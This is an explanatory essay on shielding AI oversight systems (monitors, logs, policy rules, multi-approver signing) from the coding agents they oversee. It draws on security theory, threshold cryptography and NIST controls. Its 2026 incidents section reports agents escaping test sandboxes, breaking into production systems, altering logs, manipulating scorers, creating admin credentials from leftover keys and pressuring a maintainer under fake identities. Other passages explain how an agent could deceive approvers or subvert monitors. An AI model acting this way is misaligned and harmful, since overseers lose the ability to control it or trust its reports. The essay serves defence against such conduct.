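# Protecting AI oversight infrastructure from the systems it oversees

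## What oversight infrastructure is and how an AI system could affect it

Oversight infrastructure is the software and equipment people use to monitor, limit and stop an AI system, called the overseen system. It includes monitors that look for misbehavior, logs that record the system's actions, policy engines that allow or refuse requested actions, approval services that collect people's consent, the cryptographic keys these rely on, and the controls that halt the system. A chatbot that only answers questions has few ways to affect any of this. An AI agent that runs commands, edits files and sends messages for hours at a time has many, because every item on the list is software that runs on a machine, under some account, and needs maintenance.

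A company's engineers might hand much of their work to an AI coding agent. The agent reads their requests, writes and tests changes to the company's software, and deploys some of them. Whenever it tries to run a command or reach another system, a program called a policy engine first checks the attempt against written rules. The rules let the agent read the test database, block it from customer records, and require a person's approval before any release to customers. A log records each attempt, the engine's decision, and the result. A monitor, which is a second AI model, reads the log and the agent's working notes and pages the security staff when something looks wrong. The staff can suspend the agent with a stop control.

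All of that needs maintenance, because rules turn out too strict, the monitor raises false alarms, and the disk that holds the log fills up. The company has therefore given five employees signing keys as approvers, and a change to the monitor, the rules or the log takes effect only after three of them have signed it. Such changes are control-changing acts, meaning that they alter who may approve, what the rules are or which code enforces them. They warrant the extra approval because one bad line in the policy rules can make every later bad release look permitted, so the harm isn't limited to a single release.

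AI developers use oversight of this kind on their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring after the fact, reviews of code changes, sandboxes (closed-off environments in which an agent runs) and classifiers that block actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such classifier. When it flags a model that is trying to escape a test environment or has reached the internet unexpectedly, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Acting this early helps protect the oversight itself, because an agent whose log is read an hour late has had an hour to tamper with the log.

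### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers faced a version of this problem more than fifty years ago, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) explained why existing machines could not do this safely. Anderson's panel considered a "malicious user" who has legitimate access, can write and run programs, and may use them to subvert the mechanism on which security depends, whereas earlier defences had mostly aimed to keep outsiders out. A coding agent closely fits this description, except that it need not be malicious and can do the same things while only trying to finish its task.

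The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of authorised uses. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program that acts) and a column for each object (a file, device or program that the subject might act upon). Each cell holds the subject's privileges over that object, such as reading, writing or executing. In the company's table, the agent has a row and the monitor's settings have a column, and the cell where they cross should not include permission to write.

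Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking.

1. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the user can alter protects nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If some programs skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

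Anderson used a Honeywell computer of the time to show that the requirements depend on one another. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that confinement while it worked on the program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system is instead counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken it several times. The same problem arises today when a deployment script is allowed to bypass the policy engine because it is considered trusted, since the script then has to meet the requirements too.

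Anderson also noted the concept's limits. It assumes that the system knows for certain who each user is, that the machines are physically safe, that nobody interferes with communications, that the hardware works, and that the builders are trustworthy. Where an outside manufacturer maintained the software, Anderson saw no way to guarantee that nobody had planted a "trap door" in it, and so wanted cleared people to write the security functions in a secure environment and keep them in one or a few modules.

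A coding agent undermines that last condition first. Suppose the company asks its agent to fix a bug in the program that sends records to the log. The agent is now helping to build the oversight system, so it could tamper with it through an ordinary code change that passes review, without breaking in. This weakens the first requirement directly and the third more slowly, since an agent can add code faster than people can read it. Experiments give this concern some support. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human go-between. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that an experimental Anthropic model sabotaged safety tools although nobody had trained or told it to. Both come from research settings, so they show that such conduct is possible but not how common it is in daily work.

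The second requirement is also harder to meet when the agent shares machines with its overseers. The policy engine checks only the requests that pass through it. If the agent's server also has a direct connection to the log's storage, or if one administrator account covers both the server and the storage, the agent has an unchecked route to the log. Such a route can arise without anyone planning it, because companies accumulate shared accounts and leftover permissions over a few years.

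Conversation is the hardest case because Anderson's mechanism only compared a request with a table, so the wording of the request could not change the answer. The company's monitor is a language model that takes the agent's own text as input, and that text can steer it. The human approvers also read the agent's description of the change before they sign. Neither the monitor nor the approvers are simple enough to verify in Anderson's sense, because nobody can completely analyse a large neural network or a person. A company that wants their judgement has to accept this, but it can compensate by following their review with a simple check at the point where a change takes effect, such as a short program that confirms three valid signatures are present.

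### Signatures, quorums and divided duties

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the number fits both the message and the key. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody or something with use of the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the key's owner was at the keyboard, understood the message or would have agreed to its effects.

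Quorum signing makes an act valid only if at least *t* of *n* named approvers sign it. If three of five must sign, a thief with two keys cannot approve a change, and the company can still approve changes when two approvers are ill. Both benefits depend on the keys failing separately. If one administrator can remotely control all five approvers' laptops, that administrator's account is a shared dependency, a single thing whose failure affects several approvers at once. Anyone who takes over that account may be able to approve changes without compromising anything else.

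Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no single party can complete or hide it. For example, the clerk who enters a supplier's invoice cannot release the payment, and a different person reconciles the bank statement. In the company, it would mean that whoever writes a change to the monitor cannot be one of its three approvers, and that the people who run the agent do not administer the log. A quorum alone does not ensure this separation. Three engineers from the team that wrote the change could approve it, and if the same team administered the log, they could also remove the traces.

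The division is easy to lose without noticing when an agent does much of the work. An agent that writes the change, drafts the summary for the approvers and runs the tests they rely on controls nearly everything the key holders know about what they are signing, even though it holds no key.

### The incidents of 2026

Until recently most of this was a matter of forethought. Three sets of public reports from 2026 have made it practical.

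The mildest example involves Anthropic's model Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In several of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than security incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

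In July, agents running OpenAI models got out of an isolated test of hacking ability and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) attributed this to the models going to extreme lengths to achieve a narrow testing goal. In a later technical report, OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping but independent controls, and that defenders should assume models may attack "the control environment itself".

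There is evidence for that assumption. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days examining the agents' conduct. METR's Ajeya Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the agents kept coordinating after they had the answers to the test, and turned to understanding and manipulating the system that scored them and might catch them cheating. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents altered some action logs within their reach, but the investigators did not see them alter the authoritative source of the transcripts. This finding covers about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week. Greenblatt also found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, but this offers limited reassurance to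 a company with an automated monitor, because the agents' target was an automated scorer.

In a separate test run, another internal OpenAI model found signing-key material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such a credential passes its signature check because the key is genuine.

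The case closest to an approval process comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. During one of its evaluations in July, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, and, when challenged, edited its own public record to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting real-world harm but concluded that in several cases the margin had been narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Some of that vigilance was luck, because a university student with no role in the approval had warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Changes to a company's internal monitor would lack this protection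 because outsiders don't see them.

It is much less clear how often such things happen. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, and AISI counted ten in 122 runs across all seven models tested. But AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt gave the agent the false impression that the task had no legitimate solution. AI systems also don't always conceal what they have done. Anthropic reviewed the earlier security incidents and found that Claude had never tried to hide evidence of its actions in them.

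In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the AISI evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and accepts the stated reason would allow such an attack. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

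Cotra told Axios that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", since the agents will be far more capable in six months and will look for holes if their motives stay the same. This is a serious objection to any defence made of ordinary software. It applies less to the mathematics of a signature, which an agent cannot get past by finding a bug, but it applies fully to the phones, servers and people around the signature. It is a reason to work on the models' motives as well, but developers still should not leave the log writable in the meantime.

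### Evidence from cryptocurrency custody

None of these incidents involved an AI system working against a quorum of approvers who guarded its monitor. The best public evidence on how quorums fail under attack comes from cryptocurrency custody, the business of holding digital coins for other people. Anyone who can produce the required signatures can move the coins, and no bank will reverse the transfer. Custodians therefore protect large holdings with quorum signing, much like the company's three-of-five scheme.

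Skilled, patient thieves have attacked these arrangements for years because the reward is so large. A successful theft is also hard to hide, since the transfer appears on a public ledger and victims with angry customers have reason to hire forensic investigators and publish what they find. By contrast, an ordinary company would seldom disclose that its internal approvals had failed. In a prominent 2025 case, thieves stole coins that the exchange Bybit kept in a wallet requiring several signatures.

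The comparison has a large weakness, because the thieves were people who began outside. Much of their effort went into getting in, which gave defenders a chance to notice them. The coding agent is already inside, with a working account and colleagues who expect to hear from it. In Anderson's terms, custody has mostly faced external penetration, while the company faces the malicious user. The custody record therefore probably makes an attack look slower and harder than it would be for an agent.

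Tampering with a monitor is also harder to recognize than stealing money. A transfer consists of an amount and a destination, while a change to a monitor may be several hundred lines of code, and reviewers can disagree about its effect. A theft is noticeable afterward because the money is gone, but a weakened monitor produces fewer alerts, which looks like a sign that the AI system is behaving well.

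However, the company has powers over its agent that an exchange does not have over a thief. It can suspend the agent, read its working notes, test it in the same situation a thousand times, and have its developer retrain it.

The record is also biased, because forensic reports describe quorums that failed and nobody writes one about an attempt that was stopped at the second signature. The reports therefore cannot give a failure rate, but they can show which assumption failed once an attacker had reached the machines and people around the approvers. An overseen system may start with that access.

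## What a threshold signature guarantees

The company's three-of-five rule can work in two ways. With a multisignature, each approver has a separate key, and the program that applies a change counts its valid signatures. With a threshold signature, the five approvers hold shares of one key, and any three of them together produce a single ordinary signature. Cryptographers have proved that a thief with two of those shares cannot forge a signature. The proof depends on conditions that somebody has to maintain, and it doesn't rule out other ways a bad change can get approved.

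### Sharing a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. Doing this with padlocks takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, while Shamir's alternative needs one number per person.

In the smallest useful case, any two of three people can recover a secret. It takes two points to determine a straight line, so the secret can be the line's height at x = 0, and each person can hold a different point on the line. The arithmetic is modulo 13, so only the remainder after division by 13 counts, and 14 becomes 1.

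Suppose the secret is 5 and the slope, drawn at random, is 3. The line is f(x) = 5 + 3x. Ana gets f(1) = 8, Ben gets f(2) = 11, and Carla gets f(3) = 14, which becomes 1. Any two of them can work back to the secret:

- Ana and Ben see the line rise by 3 in one step, so one step back from 8 gives 5.
- Ben and Carla see a change of −10, which is 3 modulo 13, and two steps back from 11 also give 5.
- Ana and Carla see a change of −7, or 6, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret 5.

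From her own share, Ana knows only that the secret plus the slope makes 8. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8, and if it were 12, the slope would be 9. Each of the 13 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so she can't learn anything from her share about which secret is the real one, however much computing power she has.

A higher threshold requires a curve that takes more points to determine than a line does, such as a parabola for three-of-five. Shamir pointed out that with a three-of-five scheme, the company could lose two shares and have thieves read two of the remaining three, and it could still recover the key while the thieves could not.

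The scheme's threshold is a number of shares, and one person can hold several. Shamir suggested that a company president could hold three shares and each vice-president two, so that the president could meet a threshold of three alone. The numbers *t* and *n* therefore do not show how many people must take part, and anyone who checks a quorum has to find out who holds each share.

Shamir's main example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the key, and a signing device reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The device stores no secret between uses, but it holds the whole key while signing. Whoever controls it then can keep a copy and sign without the executives from then on. If the company's AI agent maintains the server that does the signing, splitting the key achieves very little.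 Threshold signatures avoid this problem by never rebuilding the key.

### Signing with the pieces

The key should not exist in one place when it is created either. In distributed key generation, each participant draws a random line and gives each participant a different point on it. Suppose Ana draws 2 + x, Ben draws 9 + 5x and Carla draws 7 + 10x. At x = 1, the lines have the values 3, 1 and 4 modulo 13. Ana adds them and gets 8. Ben does the same at x = 2 and gets 11, and Carla gets 1 at x = 3. They now hold shares of the line 5 + 3x, although nobody chose the secret 5 and nobody knows it.

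Real protocols also check that the points a participant hands out lie on one curve. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) also requires participants to commit to their random contributions before anyone reveals theirs, so nobody can choose last and steer the result.

The signing step works because some signatures, such as Schnorr signatures, need only addition and multiplication by public numbers. A Schnorr signature uses a mathematical group with a fixed public element B. Multiplying B by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is believed to be infeasible. If the private key is s, the public key is sB. The signer picks a fresh secret number r, called a nonce, and computes R = rB. The signer then hashes R, the public key and the message to get a number c, called the challenge. The signature consists of R and z = r + cs, and anyone can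 check it by confirming that zB equals R plus c times the public key.

Ana and Ben can compute z without pooling their shares. The secret is 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, where the multipliers 2 and −1 depend only on who is taking part. Let the challenge be 4, Ana's nonce 6 and Ben's nonce 9. Ana computes 6 + 4 × 2 × 8 = 70, which is 5 modulo 13. Ben computes 9 − 4 × 11 = −35, which is 4 modulo 13. Their sum is 9. A single signer with the key 5 and the combined nonce 15 would get the same result, because 15 + 4 × 5 = 35, which is also 9 modulo 13. Ana's random nonce keeps her contribution from revealing her share. Real systems replace 13 with a number of roughly 250 bits or more, since anyone could break the toy version by trying every key.

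FROST is a widely studied protocol built on this idea. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it in RFC 9591, which is an informational document, not an official internet standard. A program called the coordinator, which holds no secrets, chooses the participants and passes messages between them.

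1. Each participant draws two fresh nonces, keeps them secret, and sends the coordinator a public commitment to each, computed like R above.
2. The coordinator sends every participant the message and the full list of commitments. Each participant confirms that the list contains its own.
3. Each participant hashes the group's public key, the message and the list to obtain a number called the binding factor. It multiplies its second nonce by this factor and adds the first. The result plays the part of Ana's 6 or Ben's 9. The participant computes its share of the signature, sends it to the coordinator and deletes both nonces.
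4. The coordinator adds the shares and checks the signature against the group's public key. If the check fails, it can test each share separately and identify whoever sent a bad one.

The second nonce ties each contribution to one message and one list of commitments. Earlier Schnorr threshold schemes lacked this protection, so attackers could forge signatures. Deleting used nonces is equally important, because a participant who reuses them can expose its key share. Reuse could happen by accident if an approver's virtual machine is restored from a snapshot taken halfway through a signing.

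A compromised coordinator cannot forge a signature, but it can refuse to run the protocol. Any participant chosen to sign can also block the signing by staying silent or sending invalid data. FROST protects against false approvals, but the surrounding system must handle obstruction.

### What counts as a forgery

Cryptographers define security here as a game. Bellare, Crites and colleagues (2022), in *Better than Advertised Security for Non-interactive Threshold Signatures*, set it up this way:

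1. The attacker names the parties it corrupts, who must number fewer than *t*. It also controls the coordinator.
2. A trusted procedure generates the keys, and the attacker receives the corrupted parties' shares.
3. The attacker may ask any honest party to sign any message, as often as it likes, and sees the replies. It can put a request to some parties and hide it from others.
4. The attacker outputs a message and a signature. It wins if the signature is valid and the honest parties had not already given it the replies that make such a signature legitimate.

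A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

An honest party in this game is one that follows the signing procedure. It signs any well-formed request, because the procedure has no step for considering whether the request is a good idea. Suppose the company's agent writes a change that silences the monitor and describes it as a fix for false alarms. Three approvers believe the description and sign. The monitor is silenced, but the theorem still holds because the signature is valid and nobody forged it. The approvers' devices received a request to sign exactly this change and signed it.

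The Bybit theft followed this pattern. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) note in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* that the thieves did not break the multisignature cryptography, and that a quorum can endorse a malicious request if every member trusts the same compromised approval service. Connolly and colleagues recommend that applications check messages before signing, so that participants do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". The content of that check is up to the application.

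Under earlier definitions, a signature usually stopped counting as a forgery once one honest party had replied. Bellare and colleagues considered this too generous to the attacker and defined five levels of security. In the table, *t* is the threshold and *c* is the number of corrupted approvers. The last column applies each level to the company's three-of-five rule with one approver corrupted.

| Level | What must have happened before a valid signature on a message can exist | Honest approvers who must have signed |
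|---|---|---|
| TS-UF-0 | At least one honest approver signed the message | 1 |
| TS-UF-1 | At least *t* − *c* honest approvers signed the message, perhaps in reply to different requests | 2 |
| TS-UF-2 | At least *t* − *c* honest approvers answered the same request | 2 |
| TS-UF-3 | As TS-UF-2, and every honest approver named in the request answered, except any for whom the coordinator substituted a false commitment | 2 or more |
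| TS-UF-4 | As TS-UF-2, and every honest approver named in the request answered, with no exception | 2 or more |

The step from TS-UF-0 to TS-UF-1 matters most to the company. If a scheme is proved secure only at the lowest level, the proof does not rule out one corrupted approver and one honest one producing a signature that should have needed three. This risk is minor for a small group, because Bellare and colleagues showed that any scheme meeting TS-UF-0 also meets TS-UF-1, with an attacker's chance of success multiplied by at most the number of ways to choose *t* − 1 parties from *n*. This factor is 10 for three-of-five, which hardly matters when the original chance is negligible. For twenty-of-39 it is about 69 billion, which makes a direct proof of TS-UF-1 worth having.

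The step to TS-UF-2 matters in practice. In threshold BLS, another leading scheme, an approver's partial signature depends only on the message and the approver's share. Partial signatures collected weeks apart for different requests can therefore count toward the same signature if the message is identical. If an approver signs in March and assumes that the request has lapsed, that partial signature may still be used to complete a signature in June. The company can prevent this by including a request number and an expiry date in the message and having the verifier check both.

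The version of FROST that Connolly and colleagues specify meets TS-UF-3. They advise against a faster variant that meets only TS-UF-2, because it loses the guarantee that the parties who began a signing are the ones who finished it. Neither version meets TS-UF-4, but Bellare and colleagues show that FROST can reach that level if each participant signs its commitments with a separate ordinary key.

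Cremers, Peltonen and Zhao (2024) corrected the ordering of the levels in *An Extended Hierarchy of Security Notions for Threshold Signature Schemes*. They found a scheme that meets TS-UF-4 but not TS-UF-3, and repaired the hierarchy by strengthening its top level. Bellare and colleagues had acknowledged that it was unclear which applications need which level. Cremers and colleagues built a software tool that helps answer this by searching for attacks on the larger protocol in which a company uses the signatures.

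For the company, the useful quantity is *t* − *c*, the number of uncorrupted approvers the agent has to deceive. That number is three if no approver is corrupted, and it falls by one for each approver the agent corrupts, so with two corrupted approvers the agent has to deceive only one other.

### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof assumes **fewer than *t* corrupted parties**. It holds however those parties are corrupted, and whether or not their failures are independent, but it no longer applies once the attacker has *t* shares. A shared administrator account that controls all five approvers' laptops therefore counts as five corruptions, and whoever holds it can extract the key and sign privately from then on. Some schemes use one number for the corruption limit and another for the signers required. *Enabling Threshold Custody for the Lightning Network with Nested Threshold Multi-Signatures*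 (Gerhart, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a Bitcoin payment network that withstands one corrupted member but needs three online signers from a group of at least four. A buyer should ask a vendor for both numbers.

**Static or adaptive corruption.** In the game above, the attacker names its victims before the keys exist. This is static corruption. A real intruder is adaptive. It watches who signs quickly and who is on holiday, and then picks a target. An agent that reads the company's calendar and chat could do this easily. Bellare and colleagues note that a static proof can be extended to adaptive attackers by guessing the victims in advance, but this multiplies the attacker's chance of success by 2 to the power *n*, where *n* is the number of signers. For five approvers the factor is 32, which is harmless. For 40 it is about a trillion. A static proof is therefore enough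 for the company, but a network with many signers should look for an adaptive one.

**Hard mathematical problems.** Shamir's secrecy argument doesn't assume that any mathematical problem is hard, but the signature's security does, because anyone can see the public key, which in principle determines the private one. FROST's proof assumes that an attacker who gets help with any number of instances of the discrete logarithm problem, the task of recovering s from sB, still cannot solve one more. The proof also treats the hash function as though its outputs were truly random. Nobody has proved that the discrete logarithm problem is hard. A large quantum computer would solve it, so Connolly and colleagues exclude security against quantum computers from FROST's aims.

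Quantum-resistant replacements exist for ordinary signatures but are less mature for threshold ones. One approach bases threshold signing on lattice problems, which are thought to resist quantum computers. Porechna, who works at the company EternaX Labs and proposes a rival design, describes this approach as an active research area without production use comparable to that of today's schemes. Hash-based signatures are less suited to threshold signing because the parties would have to evaluate the hash function jointly, which is impractical.

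**Honest key generation.** Connolly and colleagues allow a trusted dealer to create the key and distribute the shares. The dealer must use good randomness, keep the key confidential and delete it afterwards. If the company's agent wrote or ran the set-up script, it could have kept the key, and the approvers would not notice because their own signatures would still work. The OpenAI model that made itself an administrator credential showed that leftover keys are a hazard. Distributed key generation removes the dealer, but Bellare and colleagues needed an extra assumption to extend the proof to FROST's own set-up protocol.

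**Correct code.** The theorem is about the protocol, so its guarantee holds in practice only if the approvers' software implements that protocol correctly. Some libraries have publicly failed to do this for threshold ECDSA, the threshold version of the signature that Bitcoin and Ethereum have long used. ECDSA divides by the nonce, so the parties cannot just add their contributions as Ana and Ben did. They need an additional layer of encryption and proofs that each party has formed its encrypted values properly, and a programmer can omit any of these proofs or get it wrong.

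In August 2023 the custody company Fireblocks disclosed a group of flaws it named BitForge in widely used implementations of threshold signatures. In one family of protocols, the software did not fully check a value that each party supplies during set-up, so a single corrupted party could obtain the others' shares and with them the whole key. In another protocol, implementations continued after failed signings when they should have stopped, and each failure leaked a little of the key. The security company Verichains reported further weaknesses in threshold ECDSA libraries the same month. Developers fixed the BitForge flaws by adding the missing proofs for the set-up value and halting after a failed signing. Coinbase and Zengo were among the wallet providers that repaired their products.

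If a company used such a library to require three of five approvers, any one of them could in effect sign alone, and an audit of the approvers would not have revealed this. When all five approvers run the same library, they also share its bugs. Running different implementations would protect against some bugs, but it would help less if the missing check is also absent from the protocol's published description.

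### NIST's threshold project

A project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) aims to open both the protocols and the code to public scrutiny. On 20 January 2026, NIST published the final version of its *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). Each team must submit a technical specification with a security analysis, an open-source implementation, performance measurements and a note on patents. Teams must prove their schemes secure against corrupted parties that depart from the protocol. For adaptive corruption, NIST asks only for a careful technical argument, because proofs remain difficult. Teams may use generative AI to write the code, provided that the human members review its output and understand the technical choices.

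Three rounds of preliminary proposals in 2026 produced 26, 10 and 24 write-ups. FROST was in the first round, and several teams proposed threshold versions of ML-DSA, a lattice-based signature that NIST has already standardised. Complete submissions were originally due on 19 October 2026, but after the last preview talks, on 13 October, NIST's project page still listed the submission deadlines as awaiting confirmation. Brandão and Peralta expect a first report on the submissions in about 2027, and it may only recommend what to study next. A company choosing a scheme in December 2026 can therefore consult published specifications and proofs, but no NIST standard for threshold signing.

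### Refreshing the shares

Keeping the number of corruptions below *t* becomes harder over time. An intruder that copies Ana's share in spring, loses access, and copies Ben's in autumn has both shares, even though it never controlled both machines at once. Cryptographers call such an intruder a mobile attacker. An AI agent that works at a company for years, with a new task and new permissions every week, could gather shares in the same way.

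Shamir described the remedy in 1979. The participants change the line but keep its height at x = 0, which changes the shares but not the secret. In the example, adding 4x to the old line gives 5 + 7x, and the shares become 12, 6 and 0. An intruder who combined Ana's old 8 with Ben's new 6 would calculate the secret as 10 instead of 5. The participants don't need a dealer, because each can contribute a random line that passes through the origin. Doing this on a schedule, without waiting for a breach, is called proactive refresh. The public key stays the same, so the program that verifies signatures needs no update.

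With a weekly refresh, an intruder has one week to reach a third approver among the company's five, rather than as long as the key remains in use. This benefit depends on two conditions that often fail. Participants must destroy their old shares, including copies in backups, because Ana's old 8 and Ben's old 11 will always give 5. The intruder must also be off the machine, or it can read the new share. If the company suspects that someone has already collected *t* shares from a single period, refreshing is useless and the company has to replace the key itself. Brandão and Peralta do not require teams to build in a refresh, but each team must discuss how its scheme could support one.

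### Choosing between a multisignature and a threshold signature

Unlike a multisignature, a FROST signature doesn't show which three of the five approvers signed. The coordinator sees who sends in shares and can record it, but if the overseen system can reach the coordinator, it could tamper with that record just when investigators need it. Researchers have designed threshold schemes with traceable signers, but ordinary FROST isn't one of them.

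**Privacy.** Threshold signatures have a clear advantage on a public ledger. Gerhart and colleagues explain that a threshold script in a Bitcoin payment channel makes transactions larger and more expensive and reveals how the owner manages its keys, whereas a threshold signature looks like one signer's signature. A company's internal change log isn't public, so it has less need for this privacy. Hiding the approvers' identities from the agent might be somewhat useful, but an agent that works with them every day will probably know who they are.

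To replace an approver under a multisignature, the company edits the verifier's list of accepted keys, a control-changing act that leaves a visible trace. With a threshold signature, the current members can issue new shares to a new group while the public key stays the same. This is convenient, but the verifier cannot detect a change of membership, or even a reduction of the threshold from three to two. Shamir noted that a share is gone only when its holder has made it inaccessible even to themselves. A company can rarely confirm that, so it should refresh the remaining shares whenever a member leaves.

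A leaked multisignature key, by contrast, can't be refreshed, so it remains dangerous until the company removes it from the list. Porechna's design combines the two approaches. Each member signs with an ordinary key, and the group also computes a joint value from secret shares, so a thief with three signing keys but no shares still fails. This makes the verifier more complicated and gives each member more secrets to protect.

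For changes to its monitor, log and policy rules, the company would do better with a plain multisignature. It writes the verifying program itself, so it can make the program count signatures. Such a program is short enough to come close to Anderson's demand for a mechanism small enough to analyse completely. Approvers can keep their keys in standard hardware devices, most of which cannot compute threshold shares. A multisignature also shows who signed, and accountability matters more to the company than privacy. The security guarantee is comparable to TS-UF-1. If *c* of the keys are compromised, at least *t* − *c* other approvers must still have signed the exact change. A threshold signature is better when an existing system accepts only one signature, as many software release systems do, and the company cannot alter that system.

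## Deciding which acts need several approvers and who may approve

People have to decide which changes need three signatures and whose signatures count. A program that counts signatures can only enforce those decisions, and no signature scheme can correct a bad one.

### Where the principle comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One, separation of privilege, is that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. If different people, organizations or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a defence system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people both give the correct command.

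Twelve years later, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson described how businesses apply the idea to their records. They argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error, while the military worries mostly about leaked secrets. In their model, users can change important data only by running certified procedures, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. A security officer certifies that this list divides the work properly. In a purchase, for example, different employees authorize the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorize payment, so the books match what happened unless several of them collude. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people for a step at random, so that conspirators could not count on working together.

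Under one of their rules, anyone who can certify a procedure, or change the list of who may run it, must not be able to run it. This is awkward for the company with the coding agent, because the agent both writes deployment scripts and runs them. To follow the rule, the company would have to let the agent edit the scripts but use a separate account, which the agent cannot access, to run them on the live system.

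Static separation of duties fixes the roles in advance. If Ana is on the list of people who develop the monitor, she cannot be on the list of approvers. An auditor can check this by comparing the two lists, but the rule is hard to apply in a small company, where the few people who understand the monitor are mostly the ones who build it. Under dynamic separation, Ana may hold both roles but not use both on the same change, so she can approve Ben's work but not her own.

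In 1990, Nash and Poland described a dynamic policy used in commerce. It was efficient in practice, but the mechanisms in the US government's security criteria could not implement it on their own. Nash and Poland also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which separated duties sensibly but met neither the government's criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

A dynamic rule depends on a reliable record of who wrote each change. Git, the program most developers use to track changes, lets the person submitting a change enter any author name, so the company should rely on the account that logged in instead. It should also check what "dynamic" means in its software, since some systems only stop a user from holding both roles in one login session. In such a system, Ana could log out, log in again and approve her own work.

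Authorship is less obvious when an agent writes a change. If Ana asks the agent for a change and then approves it, the record shows two parties, but nobody independent has reviewed the change. When GitHub launched its coding agent in 2025, it did not let the person who had requested a change supply the required approval. The company should treat both the agent and the requester as authors. It can use dynamic separation among its engineers, but a static rule should bar the agent from ever holding an approver's key or administering the log.

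### The published controls

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies use, turns these principles into numbered controls, four of which apply directly to the company.

- AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organization to document which duties need different people and to set access rights to match. NIST specifies that staff who administer access rights should not also administer audit functions. Whoever edits the agent's permissions therefore should not run the log.
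- AC-3(2) requires two authorized people to approve certain privileged commands before the system executes them. The company could apply this to the command that restarts a suspended agent.
- AU-9(5) extends the same requirement to moving or deleting audit records.
- CM-5(4) extends it to changes in chosen parts of a system, such as the monitor. The two people must be able to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organization approved. A finance director who can't read the monitor's code would not qualify.

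All four controls have blanks that the organization fills in. A company could choose one trivial command for AC-3(2), enforce dual authorization on it, and still let any administrator change its policy rules. An auditor therefore needs to see what the company wrote in the blanks. NIST's August 2025 revision left these four controls unchanged. NIST is also adapting the catalogue to AI, in a project it renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026 after an executive order changed the government's vocabulary.

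NIST advises organizations to consider rotating approval duties to discourage collusion. Rotation can also stop an agent that knows its colleagues well from tailoring its explanation to the three approvers, if the company picks them only after the agent has submitted its change and explanation. The benefit is modest with only five approvers to pick from, and the selection may leave out the one who knows the monitor best.

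### Ordinary and control-changing acts

To decide which acts need several approvers and who may approve them, the company has to sort its acts. Saltzer and Schroeder offer a useful way to start. In their example, finding out whether a user called O'Hara could get at a certain file means checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on.

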